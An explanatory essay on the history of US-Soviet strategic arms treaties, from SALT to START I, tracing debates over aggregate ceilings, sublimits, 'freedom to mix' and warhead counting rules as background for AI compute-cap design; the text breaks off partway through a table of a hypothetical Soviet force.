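# From sublimits to freedom to mix: START I, SORT, New START and the design of compute caps

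## What strategic arms treaties count, and where "freedom to mix" came from

In strategic arms treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, limited the nuclear weapons that each could send against the other's homeland. The series began with the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which produced an Interim Agreement in 1972 and the SALT II treaty in 1979. START I followed in 1991, SORT in 2002 and New START in 2010; New START expired in February 2026. All of these agreements set numerical limits, but they differ in how far they also restricted the mix of weapons within those limits. START I put separate limits on certain kinds of missile inside its overall ceilings, whereas SORT and New START let each government choose its own combination, a right known as "freedom to mix". Proposals since 2023 for an international cap on the computing power used for artificial intelligence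 raise the similar question of whether to limit only a total or also what the parties do within it.

### Weapons, ceilings and counting rules

A delivery vehicle is a missile or bomber that carries nuclear warheads to their targets. Strategic forces have three kinds: the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), launched from an underground silo or a mobile launcher; the submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM); and the heavy bomber. SALT II, reproduced in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, defines an ICBM as a land-based missile with a range above 5,500 kilometres, roughly the shortest distance between the two countries' continental territories.

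Early missiles each struck a single target. From 1970 the United States, and some years later the Soviet Union, deployed missiles with several warheads, each able to strike a different target. These warheads are called MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles), and a missile that carries them is "MIRVed". The number it can carry depends largely on its throw-weight, the weight it can send towards its targets. SALT II's negotiators included in throw-weight the warheads, the device that releases and aims them, and any decoys. The largest Soviet missile was the SS-18, which treaties class as a heavy ICBM. It had a throw-weight of about 14,000 pounds, twice that of the newer medium-sized Soviet ICBMs, and could carry ten warheads. The American Minuteman III could carry three.

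An aggregate ceiling limits the total across all kinds of item. A sublimit is a lower limit, inside that ceiling, on one kind. For example, a treaty might allow 2,000 delivery vehicles, of which no more than 800 may be MIRVed ICBMs.

Neither limit means much without a counting rule, which converts a country's real forces into the numbers counted against the limit. Satellites can photograph silos and submarines, but their pictures cannot show how many spare missiles are in storage or how many warheads each missile carries. In May 1969 Gerard Smith, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, sent the White House an interagency study to prepare the American position for SALT. The study, Smith's *NSSM-28 Report* (1969), considered limits on launchers (silos and submarine tubes) and set aside limits on missiles because nobody could count missiles accurately.

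MIRVs made launchers harder to classify, because similar silos could hold very different missiles. Under SALT II, in the American Presidency Project's text, if one launcher of a type had held or launched a MIRVed missile, every launcher of that type counted as MIRVed, except those used for tests and training. The negotiators also counted every ICBM launcher at two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, against the MIRV limits.

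### Why the kind of weapon can matter as much as the number

In arms control, "crisis stability" means that neither side would gain by striking first in a crisis. It depends partly on how many warheads an attacker must use to destroy each of the other side's silos.

An attacker that fires two warheads at each enemy silo, in case one fails, can destroy five silos with a single ten-warhead missile. The attacker uses ten warheads, and the victim loses 50 if each silo holds a ten-warhead missile but only five if each holds a single-warhead missile.

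| Warheads in each silo | Silos destroyed by ten attacking warheads | Warheads the victim loses | Lost for each warhead spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 5 |

In general, suppose each silo holds *n* warheads and the attacker fires *k* warheads at it, with a probability *P* of destroying it. The attacker destroys *nP/k* warheads on average for each one it fires, so it destroys more than it fires when *n* is larger than *k/P*. The table assumes perfect weapons, so *P* is 1. If each warhead independently has a 70 per cent chance of arriving and destroying the silo, two of them give *P* = 1 − 0.3² = 0.91, and the threshold is about 2.2 warheads per silo. A Minuteman III with three warheads is then worth attacking on this measure. At a 40 per cent chance, *P* falls to 0.64 and the threshold rises to about 3.1, so the same missile is no longer worth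 attacking.

A country with 1,000 warheads could put them in 100 silos, ten to a silo, or in 1,000 silos, one to a silo. To aim two warheads at every silo, an attacker would need 200 in the first case and 2,000 in the second. An aggregate ceiling on warheads treats these two forces as equal, though the first is far more tempting to attack. A ceiling on launchers is little better, because it gives each side a reason to load as many warheads as possible on each launcher.

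All this rests on assumptions that officials disputed in the 1970s, including how many warheads an attacker could usefully aim at one silo, since the first explosion can wreck warheads arriving behind it. The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council* for September 1974 record a CIA briefing to President Gerald Ford on how well both sides' silos would survive an attack, with charts that assumed up to three warheads per target. General George Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, objected that American planners did not know how to time an attack that well, and that their own war games had produced less pessimistic results. Carl Duckett of the CIA added that recent work by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, suggested a practical maximum of two per silo.

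Accuracy was just as uncertain. In 1969, Smith and the other agencies expected the new Poseidon SLBM to be excellent against hardened targets. A few years later, according to the U.S. Defense Department's official history, Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger argued that Poseidon's small warheads and limited accuracy left it unable to destroy Soviet silos. A MIRVed missile threatens silos only if its warheads are accurate or powerful enough. American officials worried so much about Soviet throw-weight partly because it allowed warheads of about a megaton each.

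The arithmetic also holds only if the victim waits for the attack to land before launching its own missiles. A government that launched on warning would leave the incoming warheads to hit empty silos, but it would have to decide within minutes on limited information. Smith's report treated that "hair-trigger" posture as a danger in its own right.

Submarines change the result more thoroughly. An attacker cannot aim at a submarine it cannot find, so the number of warheads on board makes no difference to the exchange while the boat is hidden at sea. In port, the boat is a very valuable target. Mobile ICBMs gain some of the same protection, since the attacker must find them or bombard the whole area in which they might be. Bombers can take off on warning, and they are also poor weapons for a surprise attack. Pifer (2010) notes in *New START* that they fly more slowly than missiles, can turn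 back, and have to get past air defences. American negotiators have used these arguments for decades to press for lenient counting of bombers.

Surviving forces of this kind limit what the silo arithmetic can prove. Smith's report estimated that, in a war at the end of fiscal year 1970, each side would lose more people if it struck first than if it struck second. The Soviet Union would lose 120 million rather than 100 million, and the United States 110 million rather than 100 million. The report also calculated that any one of the three American components, whether ICBMs, SLBMs or bombers, could kill at least 29 per cent of the Soviet population in retaliation, so destroying every silo would not have disarmed the United States. Officials who wanted limits on MIRVs worried that, as each missile became able to destroy several others, the reasons not to strike first in a crisis would weaken.

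### The argument of 1969

The phrase "freedom to mix" was in official use before the SALT talks opened. The basic plan in Smith's study assumed a separate agreed total for each type of launcher. The study then examined three "freedom-to-mix" cases, in which a party could replace one type with another within a fixed total. The first allowed exchanges between fixed ICBMs and missiles at sea, and the second between fixed and mobile ICBMs. The third concerned defensive missiles on land and on ships.

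Supporters argued that freedom to mix would help nuclear forces survive an attack. If Soviet missiles became accurate enough to threaten American silos, the United States could move launchers to sea without breaking the treaty. The option might have value even if nobody used it, because a government would have less reason to spend money on weapons for attacking silos if it knew its rival could move launchers to sea. Supporters also argued that a well-designed mix was stronger than any single system, since the opponent would have to find a different counter to each part. Even a Soviet move to sea would have helped the United States, because Soviet SLBMs were too inaccurate to attack American silos.

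Opponents argued first that freedom to mix would be hard to verify. A satellite picture of a new submarine would not show whether it was an illegal addition or a lawful replacement, so the other side would have to confirm that an equal number of launchers had gone out of service elsewhere. Advance notice and inspection of abandoned sites could ease the problem, though less so if the replacements were mobile. Opponents also expected each side to feel pressure to use the option as a hedge against the other's use of it, which would feed competition and raise arms budgets even under a fixed total. Finally, they argued that nobody would need to change the mix if the treaty could restrain missile accuracy and MIRVs, because silos would remain safe. Without those restraints, stronger silos might be a better remedy than expensive submarines.

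Supporters wanted freedom to mix so that a side could repair a force that had become vulnerable. Opponents preferred to fix the makeup of both forces so that neither would become vulnerable. The agencies did not settle the matter, and the study passed it on unresolved.

They also split over whether to seek a ban on MIRVs. This dispute was closely connected to the other because, without MIRVs, a limit on launchers would have come close to limiting the number of targets each side could strike, and the choice between silo and submarine would have carried less risk. No ban followed. The only practical way to verify one was to stop flight tests before either side had finished them, and by 1 June 1969 the United States had already completed 14 of 52 planned tests.

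### One-way substitution in 1972

The Interim Agreement of 1972 took neither position in full. It limited launchers by type and at unequal levels. A 1973 NATO document gives the ICBM ceilings as 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union, with baseline SLBM ceilings of 656 and 740. The agreement did not limit bombers, in which the United States was far ahead. It restricted the size of silos but otherwise did almost nothing to limit the quality of missiles, and it placed no limit on MIRVs.

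The parties could shift launchers between the two ceilings in only one direction, from land to sea. A party could retire ICBM launchers of types deployed before 1964, or launchers on older submarines, and build the same number of modern SLBM launchers. It could not replace submarines with new silos, because both sides had agreed not to start building more fixed ICBM launchers. The Soviet Union could go up to 950 modern SLBMs this way, 210 above its baseline. If it gave up 210 old ICBMs to do so, it would have 1,408 ICBMs left, and its total would stay at 2,358 launchers. The United States could exchange its 54 old Titan missiles for 54 more launchers at sea, which would have raised its SLBM launchers to 710.

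This was half of the first 1969 case. It allowed a shift towards launchers that were harder to destroy, but not a shift back.

### Equal totals or shaped forces: the debate of 1974

Congress objected to the unequal numbers and passed an amendment, sponsored by Senator Henry Jackson, calling for equal numbers in any later treaty. But the two forces were hard to compare. In the U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council* from the autumn of 1974, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told President Ford that the United States had about twice as much throw-weight in submarines as on land, while the Soviet Union had six or seven times as much on land as in submarines.

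Kissinger's simplest option was an equal limit on each country's total of missiles and bombers, perhaps 2,000, "leaving the composition of the forces to each side". The United States would have given up only older weapons. The Soviet Union, which he expected to keep about 2,500, would have had to cut more. But the option didn't limit MIRVs, and Kissinger thought Moscow would conclude from the offer that the United States meant to put MIRVs on all its missiles, and would then do the same.

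The alternatives were meant to shape the forces. One would have combined equal totals with a limit of 6 million pounds on missile throw-weight. The United States had about 4.5 million, so the limit would barely have constrained it. The Soviet Union's new medium-sized ICBMs had a throw-weight of 7,000 pounds each, so it could have kept about 850 of them, and only by giving up every heavy ICBM and every submarine missile. Another option gave each side an advantage. For example, the Soviet Union might have 2,200 delivery vehicles to the United States' 2,000, while the United States had 1,350 MIRVed missiles to the Soviet Union's 1,050. Fred Iklé, who had succeeded Smith at the arms control agency, proposed a variant he called "equal rights unequally exercised", in which both sides could choose either more missiles with fewer MIRVs or fewer missiles with more MIRVs.

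Moscow had already refused several limits that would have shaped its forces, including a sublimit of 380 on its MIRVed ICBMs. When Kissinger proposed equal throw-weight for MIRVed ICBMs in March 1974, with no limit on MIRVs at sea, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev objected that the Americans wanted to restrict the technology the Soviet Union was good at and leave their own alone. He had a point, since a sublimit on one kind of weapon falls hardest on the side that has built the most of it, even when the number is the same for both.

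Schlesinger told Ford that a simple agreement on numbers could come quickly. He said limits on MIRVs and throw-weight would do more for stability, but the Soviet side would need a long education in why they mattered, which would delay a treaty.

### Vladivostok and the nested ceilings of SALT II

Ford and Brezhnev met near Vladivostok in November 1974 and agreed on limits for the next treaty. Their public statement, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Vladivostok Agreement* (1974), referred only to "a certain agreed aggregate number" of delivery vehicles and another of MIRVed missiles. The figures were in a confidential aide-mémoire, whose contents appear in a history of the negotiations hosted by the Aerospace Corporation (2021). Each side could have 2,400 delivery vehicles, of which 1,320 could be MIRVed. They also agreed to ban new land-based ICBM launchers and to have the treaty run through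 1985.

Vladivostok gave each side equal totals with a single sublimit, and left a wide choice of forces within them. A party could still put all 1,320 of its MIRVed missiles in silos, the most dangerous arrangement according to the exchange arithmetic. A draft treaty of November 1975 in the Ford Presidential Library already had the aggregate limit in its third article and the MIRV limit in its fifth, where they would remain. The talks then stalled over weapons that did not fit easily under either limit. The Federation of American Scientists' account names long-range cruise missiles and the Soviet Backfire bomber, which the United States wanted to count as a heavy bomber. In March 1977 President Jimmy Carter's administration proposed a more ambitious agreement with lower ceilings, and the Soviet Union rejected it.

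The treaty that Carter and Brezhnev signed in Vienna in June 1979 had four ceilings, each inside the one before.

| Ceiling | What counted against it |
|---|---|
| 2,250 | All ICBM and SLBM launchers, heavy bombers and air-launched ballistic missiles (2,400 until the end of 1980) |
| 1,320 | All MIRVed missiles, plus heavy bombers with long-range cruise missiles |
| 1,200 | All MIRVed missiles |
| 820 | MIRVed ICBMs |

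SALT II kept the Vladivostok limit of 1,320 on MIRVed missiles but also counted bombers with cruise missiles toward it. It added a limit of 820 on land-based MIRVed missiles, 500 fewer than the Vladivostok terms allowed.

The American Presidency Project's text also gives each party "the right to determine the composition of these aggregates". This is freedom to mix, within the most elaborate set of sublimits the two countries had yet agreed. How much freedom it gave a party depended on the forces that party started with. A party with 820 MIRVed ICBMs had room for 380 MIRVed SLBMs, 120 bombers with cruise missiles and 930 other delivery vehicles. It could replace MIRVed ICBMs with MIRVed SLBMs, up to 1,200 of them, or with bombers, but it could not have more than 820 MIRVed ICBMs. The one-way substitution allowed in 1972 had become a general principle that a party could always move out of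 the most threatening category but could move into it only up to a fixed number.

Other clauses narrowed the choice further by barring the parties from building new fixed ICBM launchers or converting launchers for lighter ICBMs to hold heavy ones. A protocol due to last until the end of 1981 banned the deployment of mobile ICBMs. New or converted launchers for MIRVed missiles had to look different on the outside from launchers for missiles without MIRVs. This made each substitution visible, which partly answered the verification objection of 1969.

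Even so, the nested limits did not remove the danger they were meant to address, because they limited launchers and left the heaviest missiles in place. The CIA had told Ford in 1974 that about 300 Soviet silos were candidates for the SS-18. At ten warheads each, the most that SALT II allowed on any ICBM, those missiles could carry 3,000 warheads. That was enough to aim two at each of 1,500 silos, and the United States had 1,054. Removing the danger would have required a treaty that cut the number of heavy missiles or limited warheads directly, as START I later did with separate warhead sublimits for heavy and mobile ICBMs.

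SALT II never entered into force because the United States declined to ratify it after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Carter and then Ronald Reagan nevertheless pledged to observe its terms as long as the Soviet Union did, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, and Brezhnev made a similar commitment.

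## START I, 1982 to 1991: ceilings with sublimits inside them

SALT II limited launchers, so a side could comply with it while adding thousands of warheads. The Reagan administration wanted the next treaty to cut forces and limit warheads directly. In 1981 it recast the negotiations as the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START), according to the U.S. State Department, and President Reagan announced his terms in a speech at Eureka College on 9 May 1982. Agreement took another nine years. Nazarkin (2001), who took part for the Soviet side, lists six summits and about twenty meetings of foreign ministers that led to more than 900 pages of treaty documents. The two governments agreed on the overall totals in 1986 but argued for much longer about which weapons to limit separately within those totals.

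### The American offer of 1982

Lowenthal's *The START Proposal* (1982) summarised for Congress the first phase of Reagan's offer. Each side could keep 5,000 warheads on no more than 850 ICBMs and SLBMs, with at most 2,500 of the warheads on ICBMs. The chronology *Strategic Nuclear Weapons* adds a sublimit of 110 heavy ICBMs. The offer left bombers, in which the United States was ahead, to a second phase.

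The Congressional Research Service (1982) calculated what each side would have to eliminate. For its chart, it assumed that the 5,000 warheads would be divided equally between land and sea and that the throw-weight limit would be close to the existing American level.

| Limit | United States eliminates | Soviet Union eliminates |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 missile warheads | 2,452 | 2,400 |
| 850 missiles | 746 | 1,498 |
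| 2,500 ICBM warheads | 0 | 3,000 |
| 2,500 SLBM warheads | 2,452 | 0 |
| 4 million pounds of throw-weight | 0 | 7 million pounds |

The two sides would have given up almost the same number of warheads, but all the American cuts would have come from submarines and all the Soviet cuts from land-based missiles. Going by the chart, the Soviet Union had about 5,500 warheads on ICBMs and 1,900 on SLBMs. Under the ceiling of 5,000 alone, it could have scrapped its submarine missiles and kept 5,000 warheads on ICBMs. The sublimit would have halved that number and left room for 600 more Soviet warheads at sea. American officials wanted this shift from land to sea because they regarded MIRVed missiles in silos as the main danger to crisis stability.

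They also wanted to reduce Soviet throw-weight, which was about three times the American total. Reagan had put that off to the second phase, but the Pentagon pressed for some reduction sooner. Time's *At the other Geneva arms talks, the U.S. digs in* reported a new American demand that the Soviet Union remove two-thirds of its launchers for the SS-18 and the SS-19, a smaller ICBM with six warheads.

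### How the totals became 6,000 and 1,600

The Soviet Union suspended the talks at the end of 1983, after NATO began to deploy intermediate-range missiles in Western Europe. They resumed in March 1985. That September, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze brought Reagan a proposal to limit each side to 6,000 warheads, with no more than 60 per cent of them in any one basing mode (land, sea or air).

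The Soviet side was also proposing a sublimit, which worked out at 3,600 warheads for each basing mode. It would have forced the Soviet Union to cut its ICBMs and the United States to cut its submarine forces, which had carried about 4,950 warheads in 1982.

The American reply in November allowed 4,500 warheads on missiles, with no more than 3,000 on ICBMs and no more than 1,500 on heavy ICBMs. It also proposed banning mobile ICBMs as too hard to verify. Bombers could carry 1,500 long-range cruise missiles, which brought the total to 6,000. Time's *Reagan Makes a New Offer* noted that the cruise missile limit restricted an American strength, since the Air Force planned to buy more than 3,000 of them.

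During 1986 both governments proposed higher warhead limits as an interim step, the Soviet Union 8,000 and the United States 7,500, each with 1,600 delivery vehicles. When Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev met at Reykjavik in October, they went back to 6,000 warheads and kept the limit of 1,600 delivery vehicles. They also agreed that a heavy bomber without cruise missiles would count as one warhead, however many bombs it carried. The summit then broke down over Reagan's missile defence programme, but the treaty kept both limits unchanged.

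The sublimits remained open. In *NSDD 256*, a directive issued after Reykjavik, the White House told its negotiator that the United States preferred limits of 3,000 ICBM warheads and 1,500 on the most threatening missiles. If the Soviet side accepted sublimits of this kind, the United States could go up to 3,300 and 1,650, which the directive describes as splitting the difference with the Soviet percentage limit. The 3,300 is halfway between the American 3,000 and the 3,600 that 60 per cent of 6,000 would allow.

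### The missile ceiling of 4,900, and the ICBM sublimit Washington dropped

The hardest bargaining took place at the Washington summit in December 1987, between Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, and Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1987) for 9 December records that both men accepted a ceiling on ballistic missile warheads within the total of 6,000, but Nitze wanted 4,800 and the Soviet draft had 5,100.

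They disagreed more seriously about a further limit of 3,300. The draft applied it to ICBM warheads or SLBM warheads, and Nitze wanted to delete the reference to SLBMs "so that there would be freedom to mix". Under his proposal, either side could move warheads from land to sea, up to the limit for all missiles, but could not put more than 3,300 on land. SALT II had worked in much the same way.

Akhromeyev said the Soviet Union would not exceed 3,300 ICBM warheads in any case, but he objected to the limit in principle. If the Americans would not accept a sublimit on submarines, he saw no reason to accept one on ICBMs, and he proposed removing both. Ambassador Ronald Lehman answered that a limit the Soviet Union did not mean to exceed should cause it no difficulty. Nitze pointed out that the same number would bind the United States. Akhromeyev conceded that this might be legally correct, but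 said the limit would in practice be a Soviet concession because the two sides had built their forces so differently. The 1982 chart supports him, since even a limit of 2,500 would have required no cut in American ICBM warheads.

The two delegations met again to go through the draft page by page. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* of that meeting records that Akhromeyev would not yet commit to a number between 4,800 and 5,100, but accepted wording that let the Americans bring up the 3,300 figure later. The department's *Editorial Note* shows that the two men were still negotiating on 10 December while Reagan and Gorbachev held their last meeting. The joint statement issued that day, as published by the Reagan Library (1987), set a combined ceiling of 4,900 on ICBM and SLBM warheads, which was nearer to the American figure than to the Soviet one. It set no separate ceiling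 for either type.

Nitze tried again in March 1988. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he said that the United States had already dropped its sublimit of 1,650 and that the Soviet side seemed ready to drop a limit of 1,100 on bomber weapons. That left the 3,300, which he offered to record in some form other than a sublimit. The Soviet negotiator, Aleksei Obukhov, proposed two alternatives. The 3,300 could apply to ICBMs and SLBMs alike, together with the limit of 1,100 on bomber weapons, or each side could decide how to divide its missile warheads between land and sea. With the second alternative, the Soviet Union was by then offering complete freedom to mix between land and sea, which the United States was turning down.

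The incoming Bush administration kept the demand at first. In *Note From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Scowcroft sent President George H. W. Bush a 1989 staff paper in which all the agencies agreed to begin with a sublimit of 3,000 to 3,300 but differed on whether to hint that the United States might be flexible about it. The treaty signed two years later has no such sublimit, which is close to Obukhov's second alternative. A party could therefore put all 4,900 of its missile warheads on land, 1,600 more than Nitze had wanted to allow. Akhromeyev had said the Soviet Union would not go above 3,300, but the treaty did not require this.

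### Heavy missiles and throw-weight

The Americans did better with the SS-18. The Soviet draft treaty of July 1987 offered to halve the heavy ICBM force. By December the two sides had agreed on limits of 154 missiles and 1,540 warheads, and Akhromeyev told Nitze that his government had accepted the separate warhead figure to meet American concerns. PNND's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* summarises a side letter to the treaty in which the Soviet Union undertook to eliminate 22 SS-18 launchers a year for seven years, a total of 154, or the other half of the force.

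American negotiators also hoped that the remaining heavy missiles would disappear with age. In 1988 they asked for a ban on new types, modernisation and flight tests. The Soviet side accepted only the ban on new types, and Nitze complained that the Soviet Union could then keep a heavy force indefinitely while the United States had no right to build one. Secretary of State James Baker had dropped a demand to end production in 1993 by the time he met Shevardnadze in Moscow in May 1990, but he still wanted limits on flight tests. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Shevardnadze told him that he had nothing to add on heavy missiles and that the two sides could take them up in a later negotiation.

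The compromise restricted changes to the heavy missile force but did not phase it out. The Bush Library's *Soviet-United States Joint Statement* of 1990 lists bans on new types of heavy ICBM and on mobile launchers for heavy ICBMs. Under the treaty, neither side could increase the throw-weight of existing heavy missiles, and each could build new silos for them only to replace silos it had destroyed.

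The throw-weight limit began in December 1987 as a Soviet offer to halve the Soviet total, which the Soviet negotiators wanted to record in a unilateral statement. Lehman insisted on making the resulting level a ceiling for both countries. Akhromeyev agreed, but the United States was so far below the proposed ceiling that the change had little effect on it. An American estimate from 1985 put Soviet missile throw-weight above 5,400 metric tons and American throw-weight below 1,900. The final ceiling was 3,600 metric tons, which the chronology describes as a Soviet cut of 46 per cent. It was one of the last points to be settled, and the Los Angeles Times article *Only One Issue Bars Arms Pact, Baker Reports* named throw-weight as the one remaining obstacle in July 1991.

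### The late agreement on mobile missiles

Mobile ICBMs were hard to count as well as destroy, so for several years the United States sought to ban them. The Soviet Union was deploying two kinds, the rail-mobile SS-24 with ten warheads and the road-mobile SS-25 with one, and the United States was planning its own.

In March 1988 Obukhov offered a separate sublimit of 800 mobile launchers. Nitze asked whether it would be better to limit warheads instead. The difference mattered because 800 launchers could have carried from 800 to 8,000 warheads, depending on how many held SS-24s. Under a warhead sublimit, each SS-24 would count as much as ten SS-25s.

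Baker withdrew the proposed ban in September 1989, on condition that Congress pay for the American mobile missiles, which it was unlikely to do. According to the U.S. State Department's *Preface* to its records of the talks, Senators John Warner and Sam Nunn told Bush in February 1990 that the rail-based MX, the small single-warhead ICBM and other new programmes would not survive without a major arms control breakthrough. In March Bush suggested to Gorbachev that START eliminate mobile missiles with several warheads, and that a later treaty eliminate all land-based MIRVs.

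The Soviet side accepted a limit on mobile warheads, though Gorbachev did not give up the SS-24. In May 1990 Shevardnadze reminded Baker that he had offered 1,200 mobile warheads, and said he could go somewhat lower if they made progress on the rules for notifying each other of missile movements. Bush and Gorbachev settled on 1,100 at their Washington summit a few weeks later. In September 1991, two months after signing the treaty, Bush halted the American mobile programmes, so in practice the sublimit then applied only to the Soviet Union.

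### Article II

The two presidents signed START I in Moscow on 31 July 1991. Article II contains all the central limits (U.S. State Department, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*). The parties had to meet them in three stages, within seven years of the treaty's entry into force.

| Limit | What counted against it | Where it mainly fell |
|---|---|---|
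| **1,600** | Deployed ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers | Both sides |
| of which 154 | Deployed heavy ICBMs | Soviet Union only |
| **6,000** | Warheads attributed to all deployed missiles and bombers | Both sides |
| of which 4,900 | Warheads on ICBMs and SLBMs | Both, but less painful for a side strong in bombers |
| of which 1,540 | Warheads on heavy ICBMs | Soviet Union only |
| of which 1,100 | Warheads on mobile ICBMs | In practice, Soviet Union only |
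| **3,600 metric tons** | Throw-weight of deployed ICBMs and SLBMs | Soviet Union |

The Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance* and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Arms Reductions Roll On* both note that the United States had no heavy missiles. The treaty's sublimits, though equal for both sides, therefore constrained mainly the Soviet Union.

The Soviet Union got something for this. It kept half of its heavy missiles, with no limit on testing them, and kept mobile missiles that the Americans had wanted to ban. It also avoided a general sublimit on ICBMs. Outside the treaty, the United States accepted a politically binding limit of 880 nuclear cruise missiles on ships and submarines. Akhromeyev had called a limit on these weapons essential, and Soviet negotiators had asked for 400, with inspections of ships. No record of the talks shows these items being traded one for one.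 The Soviet side often complained that it was making most of the concessions, and Akhromeyev told Nitze in 1987 that there could be "no one way traffic".

### Counting missile warheads

Article II's limit of 6,000 warheads applies to attributed warheads. For existing missiles, Article III assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type, and each side multiplied that number by how many missiles of the type it had deployed. An SS-18 counted as ten warheads, an SS-19 as six, a Minuteman III as three and a Trident as eight. The parties had published most of these figures in 1987. START I did not require either government to declare how many warheads each missile carried.

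They also needed to decide what counted as a deployed missile. Under Article III, every deployed launcher counted as holding one missile, so a side could not lower its total by lifting a missile out of its silo for repair. An SLBM launcher counted from when the submarine was first launched. A silo counted from when builders poured its concrete or a year after they began digging, whichever came first.

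New types of missile raised a harder problem, because a country could test a large one with only two warheads, count it as two, and later add six more. Akhromeyev had warned of something similar in 1987, when the Americans wanted the right to test a missile with more warheads than they deployed on it. He argued that a side that had done the tests could rapidly add warheads if relations broke down. The treaty addressed this by prohibiting tests and deployments with more warheads than the number attributed to the missile, and by setting a minimum for that number based on the missile's size.

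Normally a new missile counted as the largest number of warheads with which its owner had tested it. For a new type with a single warhead, or with an existing design of front section for several, the 40-percent rule also applied. In symbols, if *T* is the throw-weight and *w* the weight of the lightest warhead tested on that type, the attributed number could be no lower than the nearest whole number below

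0.4 × *T* / *w*.

For example, take a new missile with a throw-weight of 1,100 kilograms. If its owner tests it with one 100-kilogram warhead, the formula gives 4.4, and the missile counts as four warheads even though it carries one. With a 250-kilogram warhead, the formula gives 1.76, and the missile counts as one. A new single-warhead missile could count as one only if its warhead weighed at least a fifth of its throw-weight. This discouraged building large missiles with room for more warheads, because they would count as carrying more than they did.

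A joint commission had to decide whether to apply the rule to a front section of a "fundamentally new design", and until it did, the missile counted at the number tested. Each party could have no more than two such types.

### Downloading

Downloading means removing warheads from a missile that stays in service. It lets a party meet a warhead limit while keeping its missiles, but the party can later put the warheads back, which is called uploading. The more downloading a treaty permits, the further a party could exceed the limit soon after leaving the treaty.

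The negotiators settled this only in July 1991. Baker said that the outcome was closer to the American position of 1,000 warheads than to an initial Soviet demand for more than 2,150. In return, the Soviets got more of what they wanted on the number of missile types. An interviewee in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* complains that the Soviet Union had proposed to download SS-24s from ten warheads to five "while holding on to the extra weapons".

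Article III let each side download up to 1,250 warheads at any one time, from no more than three existing missile types. It named one type for each side. The United States could download the Minuteman III, and the Soviet Union could subtract four warheads for each deployed SS-N-18, an SLBM that the 1987 statement had counted as carrying seven. Each side could download no more than 500 warheads from its other types. If the United States took two warheads off each of 500 Minuteman IIIs, it would use 1,000 of its allowance and have 250 left for two other types.

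Several rules made uploading slower or easier to notice. No missile could lose more than four warheads. If a missile lost more than two, or if a Minuteman III lost any, the party had to destroy the platform that held the warheads and fit a new one. ICBMs of the same type with different attributed numbers could not share a base. A party that downloaded an ICBM type other than the Minuteman III to five warheads could not then deploy a new ICBM type that counted as more than five, which kept it from using downloading to make room for new missiles with more warheads.

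Article V banned downloading heavy ICBMs. The limits of 154 missiles and 1,540 warheads were therefore equivalent, and the Soviet Union could meet them only by destroying launchers.

### Why bombers counted for less

For missiles, the attributed number was close to what a missile could really carry. For bombers, the treaty deliberately set it much lower.

A bomber armed only with bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead. Each of the first 150 American bombers equipped with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, and each of the first 180 Soviet ones counted as eight. Each additional bomber of this type counted as the number of cruise missiles it was equipped to carry.

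The two governments had started far apart. In December 1987 the Americans wanted to count each bomber as carrying six cruise missiles, while allowing it to carry up to 20. In March 1988 they suggested counting ten, while Obukhov proposed 28 for a B-52 and 22 for a B-1. A fleet of 150 B-52s would have counted as 1,500 warheads under the American proposal and 4,200, or 70 per cent of the ceiling, under Obukhov's.

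American negotiators gave several reasons for a low number. Crews load bombers differently from one day to the next, so nobody could verify the true figure. Bombers also had to get past Soviet air defences, which the treaty would not limit. Akhromeyev replied that American bombers could use bases closer to their targets, so they would need less fuel and could carry more missiles, while Soviet bombers had to fly from Soviet territory and back. Obukhov went further and rejected the idea of sorting strategic weapons into more and less destabilising kinds.

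The compromise Baker and Shevardnadze reached in May 1990 looks like a trade. The Soviets accepted the discount, and the Americans, who had argued for a threshold of 1,500 kilometres, agreed to count cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres. The discount then covered 150 American bombers, each carrying up to 20 missiles but counted as ten, and 210 Soviet bombers, each carrying up to 12 but counted as eight. This allowed up to 1,500 uncounted weapons for the United States and 840 for the Soviet Union. The final treaty lowered the number of Soviet bombers covered to 180, but NTI's *START I* gives the capacity of Russian bombers as six to 16 cruise missiles. At 16 each, 180 bombers would carry 1,440 uncounted weapons, almost as many as the American total.

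The one-warhead rule was even more generous. An American force with the full 4,900 missile warheads, 100 cruise-missile bombers and 100 bombers carrying 16 bombs each would count as 4,900 + 1,000 + 100 = 6,000 warheads. If each cruise-missile bomber carried 20 missiles, the force would actually have 4,900 + 2,000 + 1,600 = 8,500 weapons. Air & Space Forces Magazine put the possible American total at up to 9,000.

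These rules help explain why a treaty that began with the slogan of "50-percent reductions" cut much less than half. In July 1991 each side had about 9,500 missile warheads, according to the Los Angeles Times, so the ceiling of 4,900 was a cut of 48 per cent. But the reduction in all strategic warheads was only 25 to 35 per cent, according to the chronology.

### An invented Soviet force

The hypothetical force below shows how the limits worked together. It uses the treaty's attributed numbers. The throw-weights are rough allowances of 9 metric tons for a heavy ICBM, 4 for a rail-mobile missile, 1 for a road-mobile missile and 3 for an SLBM.

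| Weapon | Number deployed | Attributed warheads each | Attributed warheads | Throw-weight (metric tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy ICBMs | 154 | 10 | 1,540 | 1,386 |
| Rail-mobile ICBMs | 40 | 10 | 400 | 160 |
| Road-mobile ICBMs | 700 | 1 | 700 | 700 |
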